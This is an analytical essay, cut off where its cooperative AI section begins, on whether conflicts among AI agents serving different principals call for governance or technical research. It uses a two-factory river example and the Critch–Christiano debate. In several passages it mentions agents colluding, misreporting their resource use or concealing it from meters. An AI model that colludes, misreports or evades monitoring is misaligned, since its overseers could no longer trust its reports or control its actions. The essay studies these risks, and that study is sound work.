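# Are multi-principal AI problems a matter for governance or for technical research?

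## What a multi-principal problem is, and what counts as technical or governance work

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone with some independence, such as booking travel, running equipment or negotiating a price. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Research on AI alignment, the effort to get an AI system to do what its principal wants, has mostly dealt with one principal and one system. But many systems serve more than one principal, and many have to interact with systems that work for someone else. A multi-principal problem is one that arises because AI systems serve several principals whose interests differ.

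Conflicts of this kind are older than AI. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) lists economics, social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions), deliberative democracy and peacebuilding as fields that have long dealt with a powerful institution acting for a population that disagrees. The problem also arises in law, where most fiduciaries (people such as trustees who owe a legal duty to act for others) have more than one principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) looks to the law's experience with fiduciaries for guidance on AI.

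People who work on AI disagree about who should handle the new version. Some think these conflicts are political and should be left to law, markets and public institutions. Others think they also pose technical problems, such as how agents bargain, how they make promises that others can check, and how one system should weigh many people's wishes. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "principal", "technical" and "governance", so they need defining first.

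### Principals and delegation

*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different parties, defines a principal as the entity an agent acts for and is accountable to. A principal can be a user, a team, a company or an automated system with delegated authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should consider but who give it no instructions. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for example, it owes the seller honesty and consideration but does not represent the seller.

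Some writers use "principal" more broadly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) allows that anyone an AI system affects may count as a principal. Affected people do have a moral claim to consideration, but unlike a principal in the narrow sense, a bystander usually cannot tell the system what to do. Calling both "principals" hides this difference, which is the one that matters most to the bystander.

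The relation between principal and system is delegation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, describes delegation as some humans wanting something done and handing responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems. To delegate well, the humans need comprehension (understanding how the system works and what it will do), instruction (conveying what it should do) and control (keeping or regaining command when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down).

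Critch and Krueger prefer the term "delegation" to "alignment" because alignment is at least somewhat clear for one system and one person, but much less clear when a system serves several people who want different things. With several systems, "aligned" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that each system suits its own principal or that the systems together produce something acceptable.

### Two factories on a river

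A small invented example will help. Two factories draw water from the same river, and an AI agent runs each of them for its owners. Each agent can limit its factory's water use or overdraw. What each factory earns depends on both choices:

| | Factory B limits | Factory B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A limits** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| **Factory A overdraws** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

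If factory B limits, factory A earns 4 by overdrawing and 3 by limiting. If B overdraws, A earns 1 by overdrawing and nothing by limiting. A earns more by overdrawing either way, and the same holds for B. So two agents that each pursue their own factory's earnings, and have no way to bind each other, both overdraw and earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by limiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

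Factory A has three owners, and they disagree. One wants the highest output this year, another expects to hold her share for decades and wants the river to last, and the third plans to sell soon and wants above all to avoid a lawsuit. Factory B's owners agree with each other. A town downstream needs the river for drinking water and has no agent of its own.

### Four cases

Critch and Krueger sort delegation by how many humans and how many AI systems it involves, always putting the humans first:

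- Single/single is one human stakeholder delegating to one AI system, as when factory B's owners instruct their agent and nobody looks at the rest of the river.
- Single/multi is one stakeholder delegating to several systems. Factory B would be in this position if it used separate agents for pumping, maintenance and sales.
- Multi/single is several stakeholders delegating to one system, like the three owners of factory A.
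- Multi/multi is several stakeholders delegating to several systems, which describes the river as a whole.

How a situation is classified depends partly on how one counts stakeholders and AI systems. For Critch and Krueger, an institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised and internally agreed enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. They treat when this holds as an open research question. Factory A could qualify if its owners settled their quarrel and spoke through one manager, but it would stop qualifying if they began sending the agent rival orders. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) examines set-ups in which a supervisor agent hands subtasks to specialised agents and combines their answers into one decision. Such a set-up can look like a single system from outside, but the supervisor is itself a principal, and it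 knows less than its subordinates do about their work.

"Multi-principal" also varies in scope. *MPAC* defines a session as multi-principal only if at least two independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. This definition covers the two factories but not the three owners who share one agent. Both cases are multi-principal problems in the wider sense used for this debate.

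Critch and Krueger also expect one case to lead to another. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. Both add principals. The number of systems also grows, because the creators can make money by selling copies and rival groups have reason to reproduce what they have seen working. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. They argue for it from incentives and hedge it with "likely". The thesis does not cover how well the people and systems will get along.

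### Three kinds of conflict

Counting the humans and systems does not show what the parties are fighting about. The parties on the river have three separate conflicts, which need different remedies.

The owners of factory A disagree about what one system should do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) formally models this conflict as a game in which a robot acts for several humans. The older version, with a single human, is fully cooperative because the robot's whole purpose is to serve that person. When several humans have different aims, the game is no longer fully cooperative, and methods designed for the single-human case run into trouble. In one variant, the robot watches each person act, infers what each values, and then acts to maximise some social aggregate of those values. The owners would presumably care which aggregate it uses.

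Commercial systems already face a version of this problem. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (businesses and developers that build products on the models) and from the users of those products. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them in roughly that order, though it says the order is not strict, and users have some entitlements that operators cannot override.

A second conflict is between the factories, whose agents serve different principals. Even if all the instructions are clear and each agent does what its owners ask, the factories' use of the river can still lead to the worst combined outcome for them. *MPAC* adds practical difficulties that come with separate ownership. Agents that answer to different principals may follow different safety policies and tolerate different risks, and some have an incentive to misreport what they are doing. Each principal also needs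 to be able to establish for itself afterwards who decided what. If factory B's agent reports that it drew only its share of water last month, factory A has no particular reason to believe it.

The third conflict involves the town, which no system serves and whose losses the table leaves out. The other two conflicts could be fully resolved without helping the town. A's owners might reach a unanimous decision, and the two factories might bargain to get 3 each by agreeing on a level of water use that suits them both but dries up the taps downstream. Even a single/single case can produce this harm, since one owner with one obedient agent can drain a river. *Governing AI Agents* cites a related distinction between "direct" alignment with an agent's user or operator and "social" alignment with a broader range of people.

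The town is not a principal, so strictly speaking its trouble is not a multi-principal problem. It still belongs in the discussion, because otherwise a deal between the principals would count as a solution however it affected everyone else. Much of what people expect from governance is protection against such deals.

### Sorting work by what it produces

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses "technical" for what pertains to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" for the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. These definitions overlap because technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support effective governance, is part of AI governance. A problem that belongs to a technical field may therefore be a governance problem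 too.

It is more useful to classify work by what it produces. Technical work produces a method, proof, measurement or program that others can use and test. Governance work produces a rule with authority and some means of enforcement. The quality of a proof does not depend on who wrote it, but a limit on water use has no force until someone entitled to set it has done so and someone can enforce it. The profession of the person doing the work does not affect the classification, since a lawyer may devise a good measurement and an engineer may sit on the committee that writes the rule.

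This category of technical work is wider than the one Reuel and colleagues study, which excludes work that directly improves an AI system's performance or safety unless it supports governance. Under the product test, a better way for two agents to bargain counts as technical work whether or not a regulator uses it.

Suppose a regional authority wants to stop the overdrawing and can impose a fine, *F*, on any factory that exceeds its limit. A factory gains 1 by overdrawing instead of limiting, whatever the other factory does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). If the authority detects every violation, any fine above 1 makes limiting the better choice for both. If it detects violations only with probability *p*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*, which must exceed 1. The fine must then be above 2 if a meter catches half of all violations, and above 10 if it catches a tenth. The authority may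 have no legal power to impose a fine as high as 10, or no court may be willing to uphold it.

This job takes both kinds of work. Building a meter that a factory's agent cannot fool is technical work, and it determines *p*. Setting the fine *F* and having the authority to collect it are governance work. Without a fine, even a perfect meter would only record the pumping as the river ran dry, and a large fine without a meter would give each agent a reason to conceal its pumping.

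Reuel and colleagues describe three ways in which technical work can help governance, and all three apply to the river. A model of the water flow could show that the town will run short, and so that someone needs to step in. Estimates of *p* for different meters would let the authority compare a fine with an alternative such as a permit scheme. The meter itself makes enforcement possible. Reuel and colleagues also say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that some governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions. Deciding whether the town gets a say in setting the limit is a similar problem, and a meter would not solve it. They warn, too, that hardware for monitoring computing could be used to surveil people using it legitimately. Likewise, factory B could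 learn a good deal about factory A's production from a meter that reports every hour of pumping.

Inside factory A, technical and governance work are harder to separate. A program can combine the three owners' wishes using any set of weights, but something like the company's articles or a shareholders' vote has to set those weights. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that resolving conflicts among an agent's principals "is not purely technical", because it involves choosing whose interests take precedence. Anthropic's document combines both kinds of work. Its ordering of principals is a rule that rests on the company's authority over its own product and on usage policies that operators must accept. Training the models to follow the ordering is a technical task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the models' behaviour may not always match the text.

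### How the question arose

The debate took its present form in an online exchange a few months after Critch and Krueger's survey. On 19 November 2020, Critch (2020) posted *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the AI Alignment Forum. He labelled ten existing research areas with the simplest combination of humans and AI systems each applies to, and scored each for how much it might help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He described the scores as entirely subjective. Preference learning, a single/single area (one person and one AI system), got 1 out of 10, while computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions, got 7. Single/single areas did not always score low, since interpretability got 8. Critch wrote that about half his motivation was the concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough.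 He urged computer scientists to prepare in advance for governance demands, meaning social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. In reply, Daniel Filan objected that many such demands are unjust or ineffective and that researchers should be choosier about which ones they help to meet. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked which of the remaining risks technical research could address, given that firms, markets and governments would themselves be using AI. He agreed that solving alignment would leave many important problems, and thought improving the relevant institutions was among the most valuable things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

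## The case for leaving these conflicts to politics and institutions

People who want to leave multi-principal conflicts to politics do not all mean the same thing. Christiano's reply to Critch is one version, and a fairly modest one. There are at least three separate claims:

- Conflicts among many principals pose no technical problem of their own. Once each AI system does what its principal wants, law, markets and elections can deal with the rest.
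- The conflicts do pose technical problems, but researchers would do more good by working on something else.
- Engineers have no authority to decide whose interests an AI system should serve, however good their methods are.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A voting software designer can think the work is technically hard and well worth doing, and still think that software designers should not choose who gets to vote.

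### Firms, markets and democracies

In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano came closest to denying that there is a separate problem. He described two "default" routes that people would probably take once researchers had solved single/single alignment. People could form firms and governments, as they already know how to do, and use the same alignment methods to make AI systems serve those organisations. Or each person could have an AI system that represents her interests, and these systems would deal with one another in markets and democracies.

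On the river, this would mean that factory A's three owners don't need a new algorithm for combining their wishes. Their company has shares, votes and a board, and the manager the board appoints can instruct the agent. The two factories can sign a contract or lobby the regional authority for a limit, and the town can vote for the people who run the authority. These arrangements don't assume that everyone gets along. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with Patel, Christiano expected groups of humans to go on competing economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of the competing.

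The argument is mainly a challenge to name what the default routes leave out. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, worried that AI might end up serving a small minority, which would take absolute power. Christiano asked her to name a method that could align a system with one user but that a firm could not use for its shareholders, or a government for its citizens. He also asked why a group that got far ahead of everyone else would adopt whatever power-sharing techniques the researchers had invented. Kosoy thought the most natural way to a good outcome was a system that collects everybody's input and combines it. Christiano found this unlikely. He thought that even if a state controlled AI systems that served it faithfully, replacing the state with an aggregation procedure would probably be undesirable.

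The default routes assume that researchers will solve single/single alignment and that institutions will keep functioning when AI does most of the work inside them. Christiano did not claim to know that they would. Sammy Martin, a commenter who was doing research in the area, suggested that studying learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination that a specific new regulation could prevent. He argued that it was too early to assume that AI calls for the same institutional improvements as everything else, and Christiano agreed.

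Later writing on groups of AI agents counts against the claim that nothing remains to solve once each system serves its principal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that cascading errors, coordination failures and unintended collective behaviour can appear even when the agents have aligned objectives and a single overseer. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly warns that agents which each meet alignment criteria in isolation can drift together into collusion or conflict. If this is right, testing agents one at a time will miss some failures.

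Christiano still has an answer, because both works compare groups of agents with single agents. Well-meaning human employees also produce cascading errors, and firms that faithfully serve their shareholders sometimes collude. Managers, auditors and competition authorities exist to deal with such failures. To show that the problem is technical, one would need to find a failure that human organisations do not have, or a remedy that they cannot apply without new methods. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that governance of these systems has no established standards or mature practices, which is some evidence that new methods are needed, though standards can be missing because nobody has written them yet.

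Koen Holtman made a more concrete case in the same discussion. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, including AI-based diagnostic equipment. Such a company must document every step of development and quality assurance before it can sell a product. A regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market if the company's processes are not good enough. Holtman argued that governments could demand exactly the same of companies that build powerful non-medical AI, without any technical innovation, so activists and politicians did not need to wait for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability research, three areas that Critch had rated at least 6 out of 10.

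Holtman's example shows that some governance demands need no new science. But it covers one company building one product, and principals can conflict through separate products that have each passed. Even if a regulator had complete records on both factories' agents and found no fault in either, the agents would still overdraw. Holtman also thought technical work was necessary. He expected the most from combining mechanisms specific to AI with processes that people run, and he wanted more weight on corrigibility (research on keeping AI systems open to correction), which Critch's list did not include.

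### Whether the research is worth doing

In 2021 Critch published a second post, with stories in which interactions among many people and AI systems lead to human extinction. Christiano's reply was mostly about priorities. He agreed that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, that AI could make this easier or harder, and that AI work aimed at cooperation could therefore be worthwhile. He thus accepted that there is technical work to do, but he argued for several reasons that other work is usually worth more.

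One was that cooperation is rarely the underlying problem. He thought that in every story of failure, people have some other problem they would like to cooperate to solve, and that one should compare improving cooperation with working on that problem directly. On this view, the factories' underlying problem is scarce water. They could bargain over it, but a plant that recycles water might be a better remedy.

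He also thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would closely resemble coordination among humans. If so, the best preparation is to improve how existing people and institutions coordinate and to study their difficulties in detail. He generally valued such work above computational social choice and above multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Critch rejected the comparison with humans and thought technical insights could improve coordination among people too.

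Christiano's last reason was that better cooperation, like greater intelligence, helps people deal with their problems but also brings new ones sooner, since human activity causes most problems. He guessed that the balance between these effects was better for cooperation than for bigger brains, but worse than for more accurate beliefs among people and institutions. He offered no measurements.

In 2020 he instead recommended improving institutions and making AI relatively better at tasks that help a society steer itself, such as helping people negotiate or draft agreements. He called the second of these one of the most important kinds of research other than alignment. It is also technical work, so much of his disagreement with Critch was over which technical work to do.

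Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was much more optimistic than Critch that "default" governance would be enough. He had put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment, in which AI systems are not trying to do what people want, at 10% if nobody concerned for the long-term future intervened. The figure was that low mainly because he thought companies already have strong incentives to prevent such failures. If Critch agreed about the incentives, Shah thought, their main disagreement was about governance. He did not argue for his optimism about governance in the discussion, so it is only an informed opinion.

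Shah argued that ordinary alignment methods could meet most governance demands. He expected that most demands would require developers to give their systems some vaguely described property, such as fairness. Developers would work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to favour it, and use research on robustness to make sure that the system still behaves that way in situations unlike its training. Shah expected this to work within a decade for demands such as that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

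This should work when the property belongs to one system. But whether two factories together leave enough water in the river depends on both agents, so it can't be a property of either one alone. Someone first has to divide the water into quotas, and then each agent only needs to respect its own. Shah's method works well for getting agents to respect quotas, but the parties disagree about how to divide the water.

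The case for working on something else also depends on researchers being more interchangeable than they are. A computer scientist who gives up social choice theory will not necessarily be good at reforming courts. By 2021 Shah had concluded from conversations with Critch that which topic is better on the margin "is not actually that important a question". Christiano denied that he was calling alignment the most important thing to work on. He and Critch both hoped their exchange would help junior researchers make up their own minds.

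### Who may decide whose interests count

The claim that engineers have no authority to choose whose interests count does not depend on either of those positions being right. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) ground this claim in economics. They distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of a system's operator, from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

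Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the failure is social, because the model does what he wants while harming other people. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so inspecting the model would not reveal which kind of failure occurred. Better engineering would help Mark if he is dismayed, but if he is indifferent, he needs a reason to change, such as a tax, a ban, a lawsuit by the people he harms, or pressure from his employees and customers.

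Korinek and Balwit also argue that a well-meaning developer cannot simply build society's goals into an AI system. A perfect altruist in charge of the system would do no harm as long as she understood what society wanted. If she misread it, or if society changed its mind, she would become a dictator. They consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct her.

Often there is no complete set of social goals to build in anyway. Korinek and Balwit draw on Kenneth Arrow's work on voting to argue that, short of letting one person dictate, no general method turns individual rankings into a complete and rational ranking for society. What society can supply is a partial ordering, meaning the comparisons on which people broadly agree. An AI system violates social alignment if it makes a choice that contradicts one of them. Suppose the people on the river face three options:

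| | Each factory earns | The town's water |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict limit** | 2 | Taps run all year |
| **Loose limit** | 3 | Taps fail in dry months |
| **No limit** | 1 | Taps fail for most of the year |

Both factories and the town rank either limit above no limit, so an agent that held out for no limit would violate social alignment. But the factories prefer the loose limit and the town prefers the strict one, so an agent can't use the partial ordering to choose between them. Korinek and Balwit call resolving such conflicts one of the fundamental goals of governance. They expect larger groups to agree on less, although they think almost everyone in the world would agree on some things, such as enough AI safety to avoid human extinction.

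Society already regulates AI systems indirectly, because the people and companies that operate them must obey the law. Korinek and Balwit call this social alignment by extension. This is enough only if operators comply with society's norms and their systems do what the operators intend. Where either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit want norms that apply directly to the AI systems. This can make enforcement easier, since bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than in the decisions of individual loan officers. But to enforce a norm against bias, a regulator needs a definition precise enough to test and a way of testing for it, so their proposal for governance also requires technical work.

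Travis LaCroix of Durham University takes the argument further in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, where he calls alignment a problem of governance "rather than engineering alone". He starts from the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for what can go wrong when one party acts for another, and he describes misalignment along three axes:

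- Objectives: does the system's formal goal capture what its principals really want?
- Information: can people observe, understand and verify what the system does?
- Principals: whose interests count, among both the people who build or use the system and those it affects?

Progress on one axis can set back another. For example, letting more people have a say makes the objective harder to specify. LaCroix's main illustration is predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the model on past arrests, which reflect where police have patrolled more than where crime has occurred. The model sends more police to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and these confirm the prediction. The residents bear the consequences but have the least opportunity to correct the model.

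LaCroix assigns different institutions to each axis. Regulators, standards bodies and liability rules address objectives; audits, incident reporting and independent evaluators address information; and public consultation and democratic oversight address whose interests count. He expects the need for these institutions to grow as models become more general and reach more people with incompatible values. He calls this a scaling hypothesis and says it is a structural claim, not a theorem.

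The argument is strongest on whose interests count, since even a perfect specification of the owners' wishes leaves out the residents. It is weaker on information. LaCroix blames opacity partly on secrecy and incentives, which disclosure laws can address. But he describes deep neural networks as largely inscrutable to human observers, and thinks it may not be feasible to verify some systems. A law can make a company disclose what it knows, but if nobody can explain a system, auditors would need interpretability research to get an explanation. LaCroix does not deny that there is a technical problem, and says in a footnote that his view complements technical work and does not replace it.

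He also thinks that agreeing on a fair procedure, even without agreeing on values, could reduce conflict over who has authority. But he notes that the group might still give the system a poor proxy for its goal or be unable to check the result, and he doubts that real procedures can be fully fair when some participants have more power and expertise than others. These objections are reasonable, but every institution he recommends has the same weaknesses.

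### Where Google DeepMind drew the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at a wide range of tasks. Rohin Shah and his colleagues sort risks into misuse by a person, misalignment of a system, mistakes, and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They note that most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment would be structural.

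They leave structural risks out of the plan. These risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create, and deciding what counts as a solution may require a wider political discussion. Each risk may also need its own approach, and they doubt that one technical solution will cover all or most of them. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

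This decision covers only what one company should put in one plan, so it doesn't show that multi-principal problems are not technical. Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing it, and they would address these with ordinary safety engineering such as testing and staged release. They leave out agent foundations too, a theoretical field that Critch had included in his list of technical areas. Problems that need a separate approach in each case may also need separate technical contributions.

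They do say that their technical work will help, because techniques for training a model towards an arbitrary target would let regulators hold models to loosely worded requirements. This is close to what Shah argued in 2020. But Shah and colleagues do not repeat his optimism about default governance. They warn instead that competitive pressure could set off a race to the bottom on safety, and that one incautious developer could make the others' restraint ineffective. However, a company document with 30 authors is weak evidence of any one author's opinion, and someone can warn about racing while thinking that governments will probably respond to it.

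### If institutions are slow or captured

Institutions have work to do under all three claims, so it matters whether they can do it in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some reason for hope. It describes different jurisdictions identifying similar principles for AI agents, and laboratories and major platforms independently adopting similar controls. But it also describes governance as lagging behind the way developers and users grant autonomy to agents, and it lists multi-agent security among the areas with many open problems. Korinek and Balwit use surveillance to explain how such lags arise. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced that labour, and new laws became necessary only once the capability existed.

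Slow institutions weaken the case for postponing technical work. Suppose the regional authority needs four years to agree on a limit for the river, and engineers need three years to build a meter that the factories' agents cannot fool. If the engineers wait for the authority, the river goes seven years without enforcement, rather than the four it would go if they started at once. But engineers who start at once may build the wrong meter, perhaps one that records daily totals when the authority eventually limits hourly pumping. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that research on future problems may produce measures that prove infeasible or unnecessary. Whether to start early depends on how predictable the rule is, and it is fairly predictable that the authority will want to know who drew how much water.

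Christiano's recent statements show how far his confidence in institutions has fallen. In September 2026, the day after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In a podcast interview, he doubted that current risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In lectures that month, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until security, governance and risk management are ready (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

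These warnings are about AI systems that nobody controls, while his default routes assumed systems that serve their principals, so the warnings don't contradict what he said about multi/multi alignment. They do weaken the hope that institutions will improve as fast as AI requires. His remedies remain largely institutional, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He also recognizes that the parties are in something like the factories' position. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his audience that not using powerful AI carries its own risks when other people, companies and countries are using it.

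Regulatory capture is harder to plan for than delay. In the discussion of Critch's post, Daniel Filan described regulators that industry has captured, whose rules tend to be too lenient for established firms and too strict for newcomers. If factory A's owners controlled the regional authority, they could set a limit that suited them and use an accurate meter to enforce it against factory B. Technical work has the same problem. Christiano asked Kosoy why a group that already has power would adopt techniques for sharing it, and the same question applies to meters. Methods that outsiders can run would at least let factory B and the town see what was happening, though they might still lack the power to stop it.

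Filan suggested asking who can make demands of an AI company, and whether a change in that group is good. He thought that letting more people make demands would probably help prevent extinction, because almost everyone wants to avoid it and outsiders may be less biased than employees about how dangerous a company's technology is. That reasoning does not easily apply to the river, where bringing the town into the decision adds another party with its own claim on the water.

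## The case that these conflicts pose technical problems

Holtman's medical-equipment company could satisfy its regulator because it already knew how to keep records. Some demands on AI are harder to satisfy. For example, a legislature can forbid two companies' agents to collude, but perhaps nobody yet knows how to build agents that comply or how to check whether they do. Critch's case for technical work concerns such demands. He thinks lawmakers seldom impose a rule that looks impossible to meet, so researchers can influence which rules become law by working out early how to meet them.

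### How research can help a rule to pass

Critch wants computer scientists to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil governance demands. Anticipating them means guessing what society will ask of AI over the next ten to thirty years. Legitimising a demand, in his sense, means making it widely known that the demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard, which researchers do by publishing the beginnings of a solution. Fulfilling it means supplying a method that works.

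Companies can also legitimise governance demands by meeting them, which gives evidence that their competitors could have met them too. A company that does this may have to contradict competitors who say that nobody can. Critch's example is Twitter's public decision to keep a civic integrity policy, which he saw as a response to pressure from its employees and civil society.

Critch's argument depends on how much research a method still needs when people demand it. Suppose the town on the river asks for a rule that each factory's agent must prove how much water it drew without revealing the factory's production schedule. If the method is ten years of research away, the factories can tell the authority that nobody could comply. They may even believe this, since Critch allows that companies maintain such stories inadvertently as well as on purpose. If the method is one year away, the authority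 can pass the rule with a two-year deadline. If the method already exists, the owners have to explain why they would rather not use it. They may still avoid the rule, because Critch claims only that refusing becomes a bit harder.

Early research can therefore affect whether the authority acts at all, as well as save time after it has acted. Critch adds the condition that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. If engineers oversold a meter and the factories then could not comply, the authority would have good reason to distrust the next claim that a rule is feasible.

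The mechanism is plausible, but a better test would be a rule that failed because no method existed to implement it, then passed once researchers had found one. Critch's examples are mostly whole fields. He regards research on fairness and interpretability as a response to demands that people already make, and computational social choice as a response to one he expects. William_S, a commenter, asked for more detailed examples of future demands that could not be met without further research. This was a fair request, because Critch's advice is useful only to someone who can identify those demands.

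### What the scores can show

The scores that Critch gave in 2020 apply this reasoning to particular fields. Five of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| Research area | Simplest case it applies to | Helpfulness | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1/10 | Companies will mostly use it to model consumers and release products sooner |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No humans, several systems | 2/10 | Companies will mostly use it to run fleets of machines that interact rapidly |
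| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4/10 | It deals mainly with accidents, and too little with harms that several parties cause together |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7/10 | Society will need ways to make collective decisions about AI |
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8/10 | Outsiders need ways to hold AI companies responsible |

In scoring each area's helpfulness, Critch took into account how people are likely to use further work in it. He scored educational value separately. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets 2 for helpfulness but 6 for educational value, because it lets researchers see how difficult it is to make several agents behave well. Accountability gets 8 for helpfulness but 3 for educational value, since there was little technical work to learn from. A low helpfulness score therefore does not mean that a topic is unimportant.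 Critch thought that most of the extinction risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complexity of what many agents can do together.

The scores reflect Critch's view of who uses research and do not measure risk. He assigned them with essentially no deference to other researchers, and Christiano said he would have ordered some of these areas differently, though he had not yet thought about it deeply.

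The low score for preference learning, for instance, depends on a guess about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thinks reliability is nearly all that matters, and that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough. If he is right, research that makes systems more reliable brings the release forward without improving the released product, and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano suggested that companies trade reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. A system with 90 for reliability needs 60 for speed, but if research raises reliability to 95, the company can release it with 55 for speed. The public gets a slower but more reliable system, so on this model the research has done some good.

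They were discussing research on robustness, which Critch also scored at 1, but he applied the same reasoning to alignment in general. David Krueger, his co-author on the earlier survey, makes a related argument in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Krueger argues that developers have little incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. He calls this stage the ditch of danger. Neither he nor Critch offers data on release decisions, and the effect of better alignment on those decisions may well differ between a chatbot and a system that runs a power station.

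A commenter called Nisan used Critch's own argument to challenge his ranking. Better alignment methods could legitimise the demand that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants, and may also be a precondition for the work Critch prefers. An agent that helps two people draw up a contract, within limits set by a third, must first be able to do what any one of them asks. This seems right, and it suggests that the gap between 1 and 7 in his ranking is too wide, even if Critch is right about how companies will use most research on preferences.

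### Why Critch ranked collective decisions so highly

Critch gives computational social choice a score of 7 because of a forecast that developers who learn to align powerful AI with individual users will face economic, social and political pressure to sell that capability, so it will spread widely. Society would then become faster and harder to understand, until people could no longer monitor what all the systems were doing together. Algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, and Critch calls the principles that society would expect them to obey an algorithmic social contract.

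He does not think computer scientists could simply write this contract. He considers existing legal norms much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively propose, and he calls social choice methods far from adequate. But he doubts that current law could stably manage an economy full of powerful AI systems, each aligned with its own user. He also rejects leaving these questions to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on the questions themselves could not check whether the answers were reasonable.

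The same post includes a calculation for AI systems that perform some operation a million times, such as making a decision with important consequences for society, when one failure would be catastrophic. If each operation is safe with probability *p* and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of 1,000,000. For that chance to be just 55%, *p* must be about 0.9999994. Ordinary institutions do not check individual decisions to anything like that standard.

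The number is correct, but institutions rarely need it because they mostly correct failures after they happen. If a factory takes too much water from the river, the authority can fine it the next day. The calculation matters for failures that nobody can reverse, and the case for exact technical guarantees is much stronger for those than for overuse of the river.

In explaining the other scores, Critch described places where existing law may be weak. He compared AI developers with drug companies. Companies generally need certification to create synthetic viruses, and certified companies must follow safety protocols and submit to outside audits. When he wrote in 2020, no comparable rules covered what technology companies developed in their own laboratories. He also observed that harms are easier to punish legally when one party is responsible, which gives companies more reason to control harm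 they cause alone than harm they cause jointly. The town's dry taps are a jointly caused harm, and Critch expected research on such harms to remain neglected because companies would face so little legal pressure to prevent them.

### Cooperation as a research programme

Less than a month after Critch's post, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a broader research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. AI research had mostly tried to make single systems more intelligent, and they expected much of the research on groups to study agents with identical goals. They wanted more work on mixed motives, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, because agents acting for different people will face problems of trust and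 deception.

They name four capacities that cooperation needs, and illustrate each with self-driving cars:

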